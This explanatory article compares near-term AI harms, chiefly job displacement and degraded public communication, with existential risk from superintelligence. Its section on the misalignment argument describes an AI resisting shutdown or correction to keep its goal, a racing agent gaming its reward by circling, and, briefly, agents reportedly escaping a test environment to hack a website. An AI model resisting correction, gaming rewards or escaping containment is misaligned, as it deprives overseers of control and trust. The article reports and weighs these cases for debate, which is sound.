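# Near-term social harms of AI and existential risk from superintelligence: how they compare

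## The two kinds of risk and how they came to be set against each other

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them into two groups. The first is harms that AI systems already cause or may well cause within a few years, such as job losses, the spread of false material online and less stable economies. The second is the possibility that a far more capable AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Researchers, campaigners and journalists have argued since the mid-2010s about which group deserves more attention, money and legislation. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when current and former staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that their technology could end humanity.

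### Definitions

A near-term harm is one that AI systems, either present or expected within a few years, do to people's work, information or economic security without any loss of control to a superintelligence. One such harm is displacement, in which a worker loses a job, or some of its tasks, to a machine. If a translation agency dismisses nine of its ten translators and pays the tenth to correct a machine's drafts, nine people have lost their jobs and the tenth has lost most of the work she trained for. Another is information pollution, the spread of false, misleading or worthless content that makes reliable information harder to find and trust. In March 2022, for instance, a fake video circulated in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to surrender to Russia. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, lists the video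 among notable incidents.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as lasting disempowerment. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, even though billions of people might go on living under it. Catastrophic harm is very large harm short of extinction, and authors set the threshold in different places. Grey and Segerie set it at about a tenth of the world's population affected, with recovery still possible, and give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical cases. They also count unemployment severe enough to destabilise whole economies, so by their definition job displacement could become a catastrophe without superintelligence.

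Writers on both sides use terms for existential risk loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The AI executive Aidan Gomez, who objects to such warnings, does much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reserve "existential risk" for extinction because most of the discussion is about that. This narrow definition is simpler, but it excludes a future in which people survive and no longer decide anything that matters.

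The argument about extinction also depends on the terms "superintelligence" and "misalignment". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous roughly as follows. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, so an AI may end up with a goal that differs from the intended one. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so it has a reason to resist when people try to switch it off or correct it. If it has meanwhile improved its own design until it outperforms people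 at planning, persuasion and other skills, its resistance would probably succeed. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine given the task of making paper clips takes resources from every other activity and then fights the humans who get in its way.

Developers have seen the first step of this argument on a small scale. Brookings recounts how an AI agent that was supposed to win a computer race learned to collect points by driving in circles. The later steps are harder to test in advance, and some experts reject them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, including the wrongness of killing everyone. Swoboda and colleagues also describe how AI could lead to extinction without superintelligence, if people with bad intentions used it to design new pathogens.

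### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The two groups are usually called "near-term" and "long-term" risks, which suggests that they differ by date. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers defined these terms inconsistently. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, contrasted immediate challenges with concerns that are both later and less certain. The two terms combine at least four distinctions: when a harm comes, how certain it is, how large it is and whether anyone can reverse it.

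Prunkl and Whittlestone separate the date of a technology ("capabilities") from the date of its effects ("impacts"), because an algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations. Research on that possibility concerns both present AI and the distant future, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits it. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own work between these two categories and think the division has led others to neglect such work.

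Present harms are better established than the risk of extinction. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than a thousand incidents in which AI systems did harm or nearly did, whereas there are no past cases of human extinction to count. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this point in 2015 when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But some near-term risks are uncertain too. For example, nobody knows for sure how many office jobs will exist in five years.

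The size of the possible effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call "extremity", is a reason to focus on advanced AI instead. The funder Open Philanthropy said it was interested in advanced AI because, other things being equal, it cares more about developments that would affect more people more deeply. Focusing on the largest possible effects means accepting more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this trade-off between extreme and well-understood problems is a main cause of the divide.

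Their dimensions do not include reversibility, although they mention how long the consequences of an issue may last. Reversibility needs separate treatment because the size of a harm does not determine whether it is permanent. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, but the societies it struck recovered. Grey and Segerie stress that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterward. Job loss falls between these cases because a dismissed translator may find other work or may never earn as much again.

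If superintelligence arrived within a few years, existential risk would be a near-term matter, while the loss of most paid work might come later, since firms take time to buy and trust new systems and much manual work would still need capable robots. Some forecasts make this a real possibility. In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Minimal AGI is the least demanding version of artificial general intelligence, which DeepMind defines as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

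The two men work for the same developer, so their forecasts are hardly independent, and neither forecast is about superintelligence. The step from AGI to superintelligence might take months or decades, depending on how quickly AI systems could design better successors. Still, if either kind of harm could come first, timing is a poor way to tell the two kinds of risk apart. In every scenario, they differ in the cause and permanence of the damage.

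Confusion about when superhuman AI might arrive has already misdirected one debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

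### How the dispute developed

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the fear of runaway AI to a wide public, with help from celebrities such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Many AI researchers objected, because existing systems were nowhere near superintelligent and were causing other problems. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called the subject "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In the same year, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in Nature. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite it as a typical statement of the near-term camp's view that long-term concerns are overblown. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the near-term camp "presentists" and the long-term camp "futurists".

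Politicians and the press took up the quarrel in 2023. In March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", as it should pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as well as academics, politicians and philanthropists. Because the statement named no mechanism, date or policy, people with different views could easily sign it, and critics could easily suspect a motive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had signed the March letter but did not sign the statement. CGTN reported in *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) that he considered the threat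 of extinction overblown and asked why anyone who believed in it would work on such systems at all.

Nature's editors answered in June with an editorial, summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, arguing that talk of doomsday does damage in two ways. First, it encourages nations to race to build AI, which attracts investment in AI companies, weakens calls for regulation and raises the danger of war with AI-powered weapons. Second, it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. The editors wanted governments to act on the harms AI was already causing.

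For a while governments shifted their attention from existential risk to other subjects, as at the Paris summit of early 2025. Brookings approved in July, arguing that an AI that could threaten humanity seemed remote and that scarce resources should go to urgent harms. The premise that such an AI was remote soon became outdated. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both announced that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, but he thought it was only a few years away.

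On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. His announcement drew more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). Welch reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published an essay about his own concerns earlier that week.

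Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and his post gave no calculation for it. Forlini complained that Coxon, too, had offered little to act on, with no documents, named decisions or proposed law. She thought the post had spread so far partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, and partly because people were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. If she is right, near-term worries helped the warning about extinction spread.

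In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied to the television journalist who had interviewed Coxon. He accepted that the insiders were sincere, but saw little reason to think that technical skill had taught them how the rest of the world works. He argued that to wipe out humanity, machines would need both superintelligence, which he expects eventually, and a motive to take over, which he does not see now or soon. Even then, someone would have to explain how the two would lead to the death of every human, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. He also thought that a decade of such warnings had made the AI companies richer and more powerful. His demand for a full explanation is fair when the claim is that everyone may be dead by 2030, but it has less force against existential risk in the broader sense, because people could permanently lose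 control of their future without all of them dying.

Other critics saw a commercial motive in the warnings. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read them as a way for insiders to present their work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described AI doom as a story that the industry had imposed. A sales motive would better explain warnings from a chief executive who is raising money than those from Coxon, who had just given up his job.

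### Three positions

Bostrom is the best-known defender of putting extinction first. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite him and the physicist Max Tegmark for the claim that the problems of advanced AI are far more important than near-term concerns. The claim rests on how large and permanent such a catastrophe would be, so a person can hold it and still think the catastrophe unlikely or far away. Its weakest point is the probability of the catastrophe, because there is no track record from which to estimate it.

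The computer scientist Timnit Gebru puts present harms first. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called the existential claims overblown and accused the heads of AI companies of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while they lobby to regulate themselves. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of doom and predictions of paradise as two forms of the same hype. Brookings also wanted concern about extinction to wait, but because the technology was remote, an argument that weakens whenever a forecast such as Hassabis's moves closer. An earlier date for AGI does not rebut Gebru's argument, which is about whom AI hurts today and who profits from the warnings.

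Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh belong to a smaller group who think the split is a mistake and want the two kinds of risk worked on together. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* argues that each camp can gain from the other. Policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens with far more capable systems, and people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. *Bridging the gap* borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure while disagreeing about the reasons. For example, someone who fears biased hiring software and someone who fears a loss of control might both support a duty to test AI systems before release. Such agreements are less help in dividing a fixed research budget, where a grant for one problem leaves less for the other.

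## How serious job loss and economic disruption could be

Economists know more about job loss than about the other near-term harms, because machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries. But that history becomes a less reliable guide as AI comes closer to matching people at every kind of work.

### How automation changes the demand for labour

In the task-based theory associated with the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine takes over some of them. A translator, for example, drafts, checks terminology, corrects and talks to clients. If software does the drafting, her agency needs less of her time for each document. On its own, this displacement lowers demand for her work.

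Other effects counteract this displacement. As translation becomes cheaper, customers may order more of it or spend the savings on something else, which creates work there. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the machine's drafts for errors that a client could sue over. Employment and wages rise or fall depending on whether these effects outweigh the displacement.

How much extra work a lower price brings depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. Higher productivity can therefore either raise or reduce employment in an occupation, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Suppose software halves the hours an agency needs per document, and competition halves the price too. If customers then order one and a half times as many documents, the agency needs three-quarters of its former hours. If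 they order three times as many, it needs one and a half times its former hours. More generally, let *a* be the hours needed per document and *ε* the elasticity of demand. If the price falls in step with *a* and the hourly wage stays the same, total hours are proportional to *a*^(1−*ε*). When *a* falls, total hours rise only if *ε* is greater than 1.

Wages may not move in the same direction as employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an argument by economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that the effect depends on which tasks AI automates. If it automates the easy tasks, fewer people may keep the job, but they may earn more because the remaining work needs more expertise. If it automates the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work and pay may fall.

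The compensating effects fail when customers want little more of a product however cheap it becomes. They are also weak when owners keep the savings as profit, or when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, because then someone loses a job but prices hardly fall. New jobs may be in another region, need other skills or come years too late for the people who lost the old ones. The effects would fail most seriously if machines took the new tasks as well.

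So far people are getting at least some of the new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, across 11 occupations including software development, journalism and office work. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers actively promoted the tools said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote them. The new tasks included reviewing AI output and fitting the tools into existing routines. 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. These are workers' own reports from 2024, and better AI systems could do more of the reviewing themselves.

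### What losing a job does to a person

Even if total employment holds up, people whose jobs disappear can lose a great deal. The classic measurement, which predates modern AI, comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992). They used administrative records to follow the quarterly earnings of a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. Among people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. The records did not distinguish resignations from job losses, so they looked separately at people who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30% from its late-1970s peak. Most of these people had probably not chosen to leave.

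Six years after leaving such a firm, these workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less (in 1987 dollars) than they would have without the layoff, a loss equal to 25% of their former earnings. Their pay had begun to fall three years before they left, and it recovered little further after the third year after leaving. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost about a fifth of their expected earnings, while those who had to leave the sector lost 38%. The weak economy in western Pennsylvania explains only part of these losses. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average long-term loss would have been 30% smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

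Job loss also shortened lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records to federal death records up to 2006 for men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. In the years just after a mass layoff, the death rate of men who lost their jobs was 50–100% higher than expected, and 20 years later it was still 10–15% higher. From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 per 1,000 of these men died each year, compared with 3.7 per 1,000 of the men who had not lost their jobs. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

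Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether deaths rose after layoffs only because firms dismissed their least healthy workers first. The increase remained when they controlled for earlier earnings and when they compared whole firms, including both workers who stayed and those who left. They also excluded men who died in the year of the layoff, because those men might have kept their jobs had they lived. The lasting drop in average earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run increase in deaths, which suggests that lost income contributes more to it than the shock of dismissal.

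The results may overstate the average harm because Pennsylvania's recession was severe and the mortality sample included no women. European findings are mixed. A Swedish study found excess deaths for up to four years, while a Finnish one found none. Sullivan and von Wachter note that Europeans often have universal health insurance and usually lose less income after a layoff. If that explains the difference, the harm from a given number of AI layoffs depends a good deal on how a country supports people who lose their jobs.

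Many of the workers most exposed to AI, such as a 23-year-old who has just lost a first office job, also have less seniority to lose than a steelworker with years at one firm. Young people who are not hired in the first place do not appear in layoff studies at all. However, there are early signs of the pattern seen in earlier layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that Goldman Sachs found workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest, with the search for a new job taking about five weeks longer.

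### The labour market up to late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so there was no general shortage of jobs. But the rate had fallen because people left the labour market, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%. The economist Carl Weinberg still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job have one. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

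Goldman Sachs tries to isolate AI's effect on job loss by counting layoffs that companies themselves attribute to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives the total as 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers ordinarily lay off or discharge far more people than that, including 1.6 million in September 2026 alone, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Layoffs attributed to AI average about 0.3% of that monthly total, and the full 208,000 equals roughly four days of layoffs at the September rate.

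The number of job cuts attributed to AI has not risen steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such cuts announced in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month. By October the figure had fallen to 1,265, the lowest of the year.

The count could be wrong in either direction. A company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI for its job cuts because that sounds more modern. But the count leaves out hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which is meant to measure the overall effect, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is noticeable but not alarming next to the 90,000 new jobs that forecasters expected in November. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend,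 although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The best evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, with data up to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment at these firms has grown by about 6%. Even in the most exposed fifth, employment has grown by about 4%, so they find no economy-wide displacement.

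Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

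Almost all of the change comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the damage. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed in either group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements what people learn on the job.

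### Why the studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard found more reassuring results in Denmark. They linked their survey to official records of pay and hours and compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the tools arrived. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

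The two studies reach different results partly because they count different workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American sample, so a steep fall in their employment barely changes the average. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at young workers, and for this group the studies do conflict. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect workplaces that adopted it to hire fewer of them.

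This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it is not conclusive. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to automate their work later, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap kept growing after that.

Some economists blame interest rates instead. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with an existing measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Adjusting for it changed the estimated gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction,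 tend to have little exposure to AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists conclude that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. But the sensitivity measure is based on data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points, and in a second sample it is no longer statistically significant. If a degree mainly indicates the kind of knowledge that AI can replace, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If recent graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education, the adjustment is right and the larger figure is too high. Exposed occupations also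 boomed in 2020 and had been losing ground since, but they have now lost well more than they gained in the boom.

The ADP figures may also not represent the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it is unclear how many.

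Job openings are not conclusive evidence of AI's effect on employment either. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that openings in October 2026 rose most in finance and professional services, two fields that should be vulnerable to AI, while hiring held steady. AI may also make job advertisements a less reliable guide to hiring, since employers can now produce them cheaply for posts they have little intention of filling.

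### Three levels of severity

The damage could stay local, spread into a long, deep slump, or end in a permanent collapse of demand for human labour. The evidence for local displacement is good, the evidence for a slump is mixed, and the case for a permanent collapse is almost entirely theoretical.

**Local displacement** means that particular occupations, towns or age groups lose work while the rest of the economy carries on. Something like this has probably begun. Entry-level hiring has fallen, and Goldman believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The Pennsylvania studies show how badly losing a job can hurt someone even when the economy recovers. For society as a whole, the harm is limited because other employers are still hiring and the government can afford to help.

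**A deep and long slump** would require many more layoffs in a short time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported Goldman's forecast and its finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If one in 11 workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each took six months to find another, only about half a percent of workers would be unemployed for this reason at any moment. If the same number lost their jobs within two years and took a year to find new ones, because everyone else was looking too, the figure would be about 4.5%. That would roughly double the present unemployment rate, before counting layoffs at shops and restaurants that lose customers.

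The AI industry could also help cause the downturn. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. If investors lost confidence, construction workers would lose their jobs first, and other firms might then use the recession to make job cuts they had postponed. In this scenario, AI would be good enough to replace some office workers but would still fall short of its investors' expectations.

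Forecasts of the disruption vary widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, which implies a much smaller change in how people work. November's unemployment rate is far below Amodei's range, but his five-year window runs until 2030. Goldman's economists expect little hiring and little firing through 2027 and a larger effect from AI after that, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

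In a slump of this kind, people who lost long-held jobs would suffer heavy income losses. But applying the Pennsylvania figures to the whole population would not give a sound estimate of deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that total death rates tend to fall in recessions, perhaps because people who keep their jobs have more time to look after themselves. A slump can also end, as past ones have, but a very severe one would still count as catastrophic harm by Grey and Segerie's definition.

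Demand for human labour would collapse permanently if AI and robots could do nearly every task more cheaply than people, including any new tasks. Lower prices and higher output would then create more work for machines rather than people. Nobody has observed such a collapse, and current data show no sign that one has started. If it had, pay should be falling in the most exposed occupations, and experienced workers should be losing ground along with young ones. But good employment figures today are weak evidence about an economy with far more capable machines.

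The main historical argument against a collapse is that people have always been more versatile than machines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology this versatility led to continued employment and rising real wages. An equally versatile AI would remove that reason to expect the pattern to continue. Comparative advantage would still leave some work to people as long as chips, robots and electricity are scarce, because their owners will use them where they earn most. Some customers will also keep paying for a human nurse, priest or footballer.

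Comparative advantage explains why some work would remain for people, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do a bookkeeper's work for two dollars an hour, few employers will pay a person much more for the same work. This limit on wages would fall as machines became cheaper, while machine owners competing for land and energy might raise the cost of housing and heating. The economy as a whole could still be much richer, so poverty would not be inevitable.

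The distribution of income would matter more than the total. Today most people live on wages, their own or a relative's, or on pensions and benefits funded partly by taxes on wages. If demand for human work collapsed, income would go mainly to the owners of chips, data centres, AI models, land and energy. Governments would collect less from wages and payrolls just as many more people needed support. They could make up the difference by taxing profits, wealth or automation, and with enough output they could give everyone a comfortable income. Whether they did would depend on politics, and people whose work was no longer needed would have less leverage to demand it.

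## How AI can degrade public communication

How a society responds to job losses, or to any other harm from AI, depends on what its voters and officials believe is happening. AI can distort those beliefs in four ways. People can use it to produce false and worthless content cheaply and in bulk. Campaigners and swindlers can use it to persuade people. Chatbots make mistakes when people consult them in good faith. And because convincing fakes exist, people can dismiss true evidence as fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

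Before a false claim does harm, someone has to produce it, and another person has to see it, believe it, and act differently because of it, perhaps by staying at home on election day. Most false claims never get that far, so the number produced is not a measure of the harm done. Researchers can count what people and machines produce, and they can measure changes of belief in experiments. They know much less about what people encounter in ordinary life, and less still about how it changes their behavior.

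### A flood of cheap content

When an article or song takes hours to make, few people will make one that hardly anybody wants. Once software can make one in seconds, even a tiny return on each can justify producing thousands. Readers, platforms and editors then have to work harder to find what is worth their time.

The figures for music are unusually good because streaming services record both uploads and plays. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play count, typically to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

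Lack of demand is only part of the explanation. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and by August 2026 it had removed more than 42 million of them. Listeners would struggle to do this sorting themselves. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a real one. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the figures suggest that the same AI songs could get much more exposure on a platform without a filter. Music is also an imperfect guide to news, because a song can waste someone's time without giving them a false belief.

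### Deliberate persuasion and deception

A campaigner can have a chatbot argue for a position with thousands of people at once, answering each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

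On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In one experiment, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but those claims tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

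People outside large companies can also build persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger commercial model. Safeguards at the leading developers would not stop someone who built such a tool on their own computer.

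Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. But when the researchers limited AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come more from how much information it can supply, and how quickly, than from any special insight into people.

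In the 2026 experiments, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. A change in behaviour is much stronger evidence of persuasion than a change on an opinion scale, although giving money to a popular charity is easier than abandoning a political party.

It is uncertain how much AI persuasion people would encounter outside studies. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would otherwise choose to have long, demanding political discussions with AI. However, campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. If rival campaigns used equally good chatbots, their effects might partly cancel out, but a campaign with much better AI would have a real advantage.

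A deepfake, a realistic fake recording or image made with AI, can deceive someone in seconds, and so can a short article. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The experiments don't show how many people would come across such an article or act on it.

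### Mistakes by chatbots that people consult

A chatbot can mislead people without anyone intending it to. Language models produce plausible text from patterns in their training data and from pages they find online, and they may present an outdated rule as confidently as a current one. Voting rules are hard to get right because they differ between states and often between counties, and they change from one election to the next.

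On the eve of the US midterm elections, NPR reported on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The researchers took common questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI products, according to the nonprofit's founder (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

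In a test on voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web.

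Other tests in 2026 produced error rates from 0% to 48%. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the highest rate, which came from a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. In May, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described a test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

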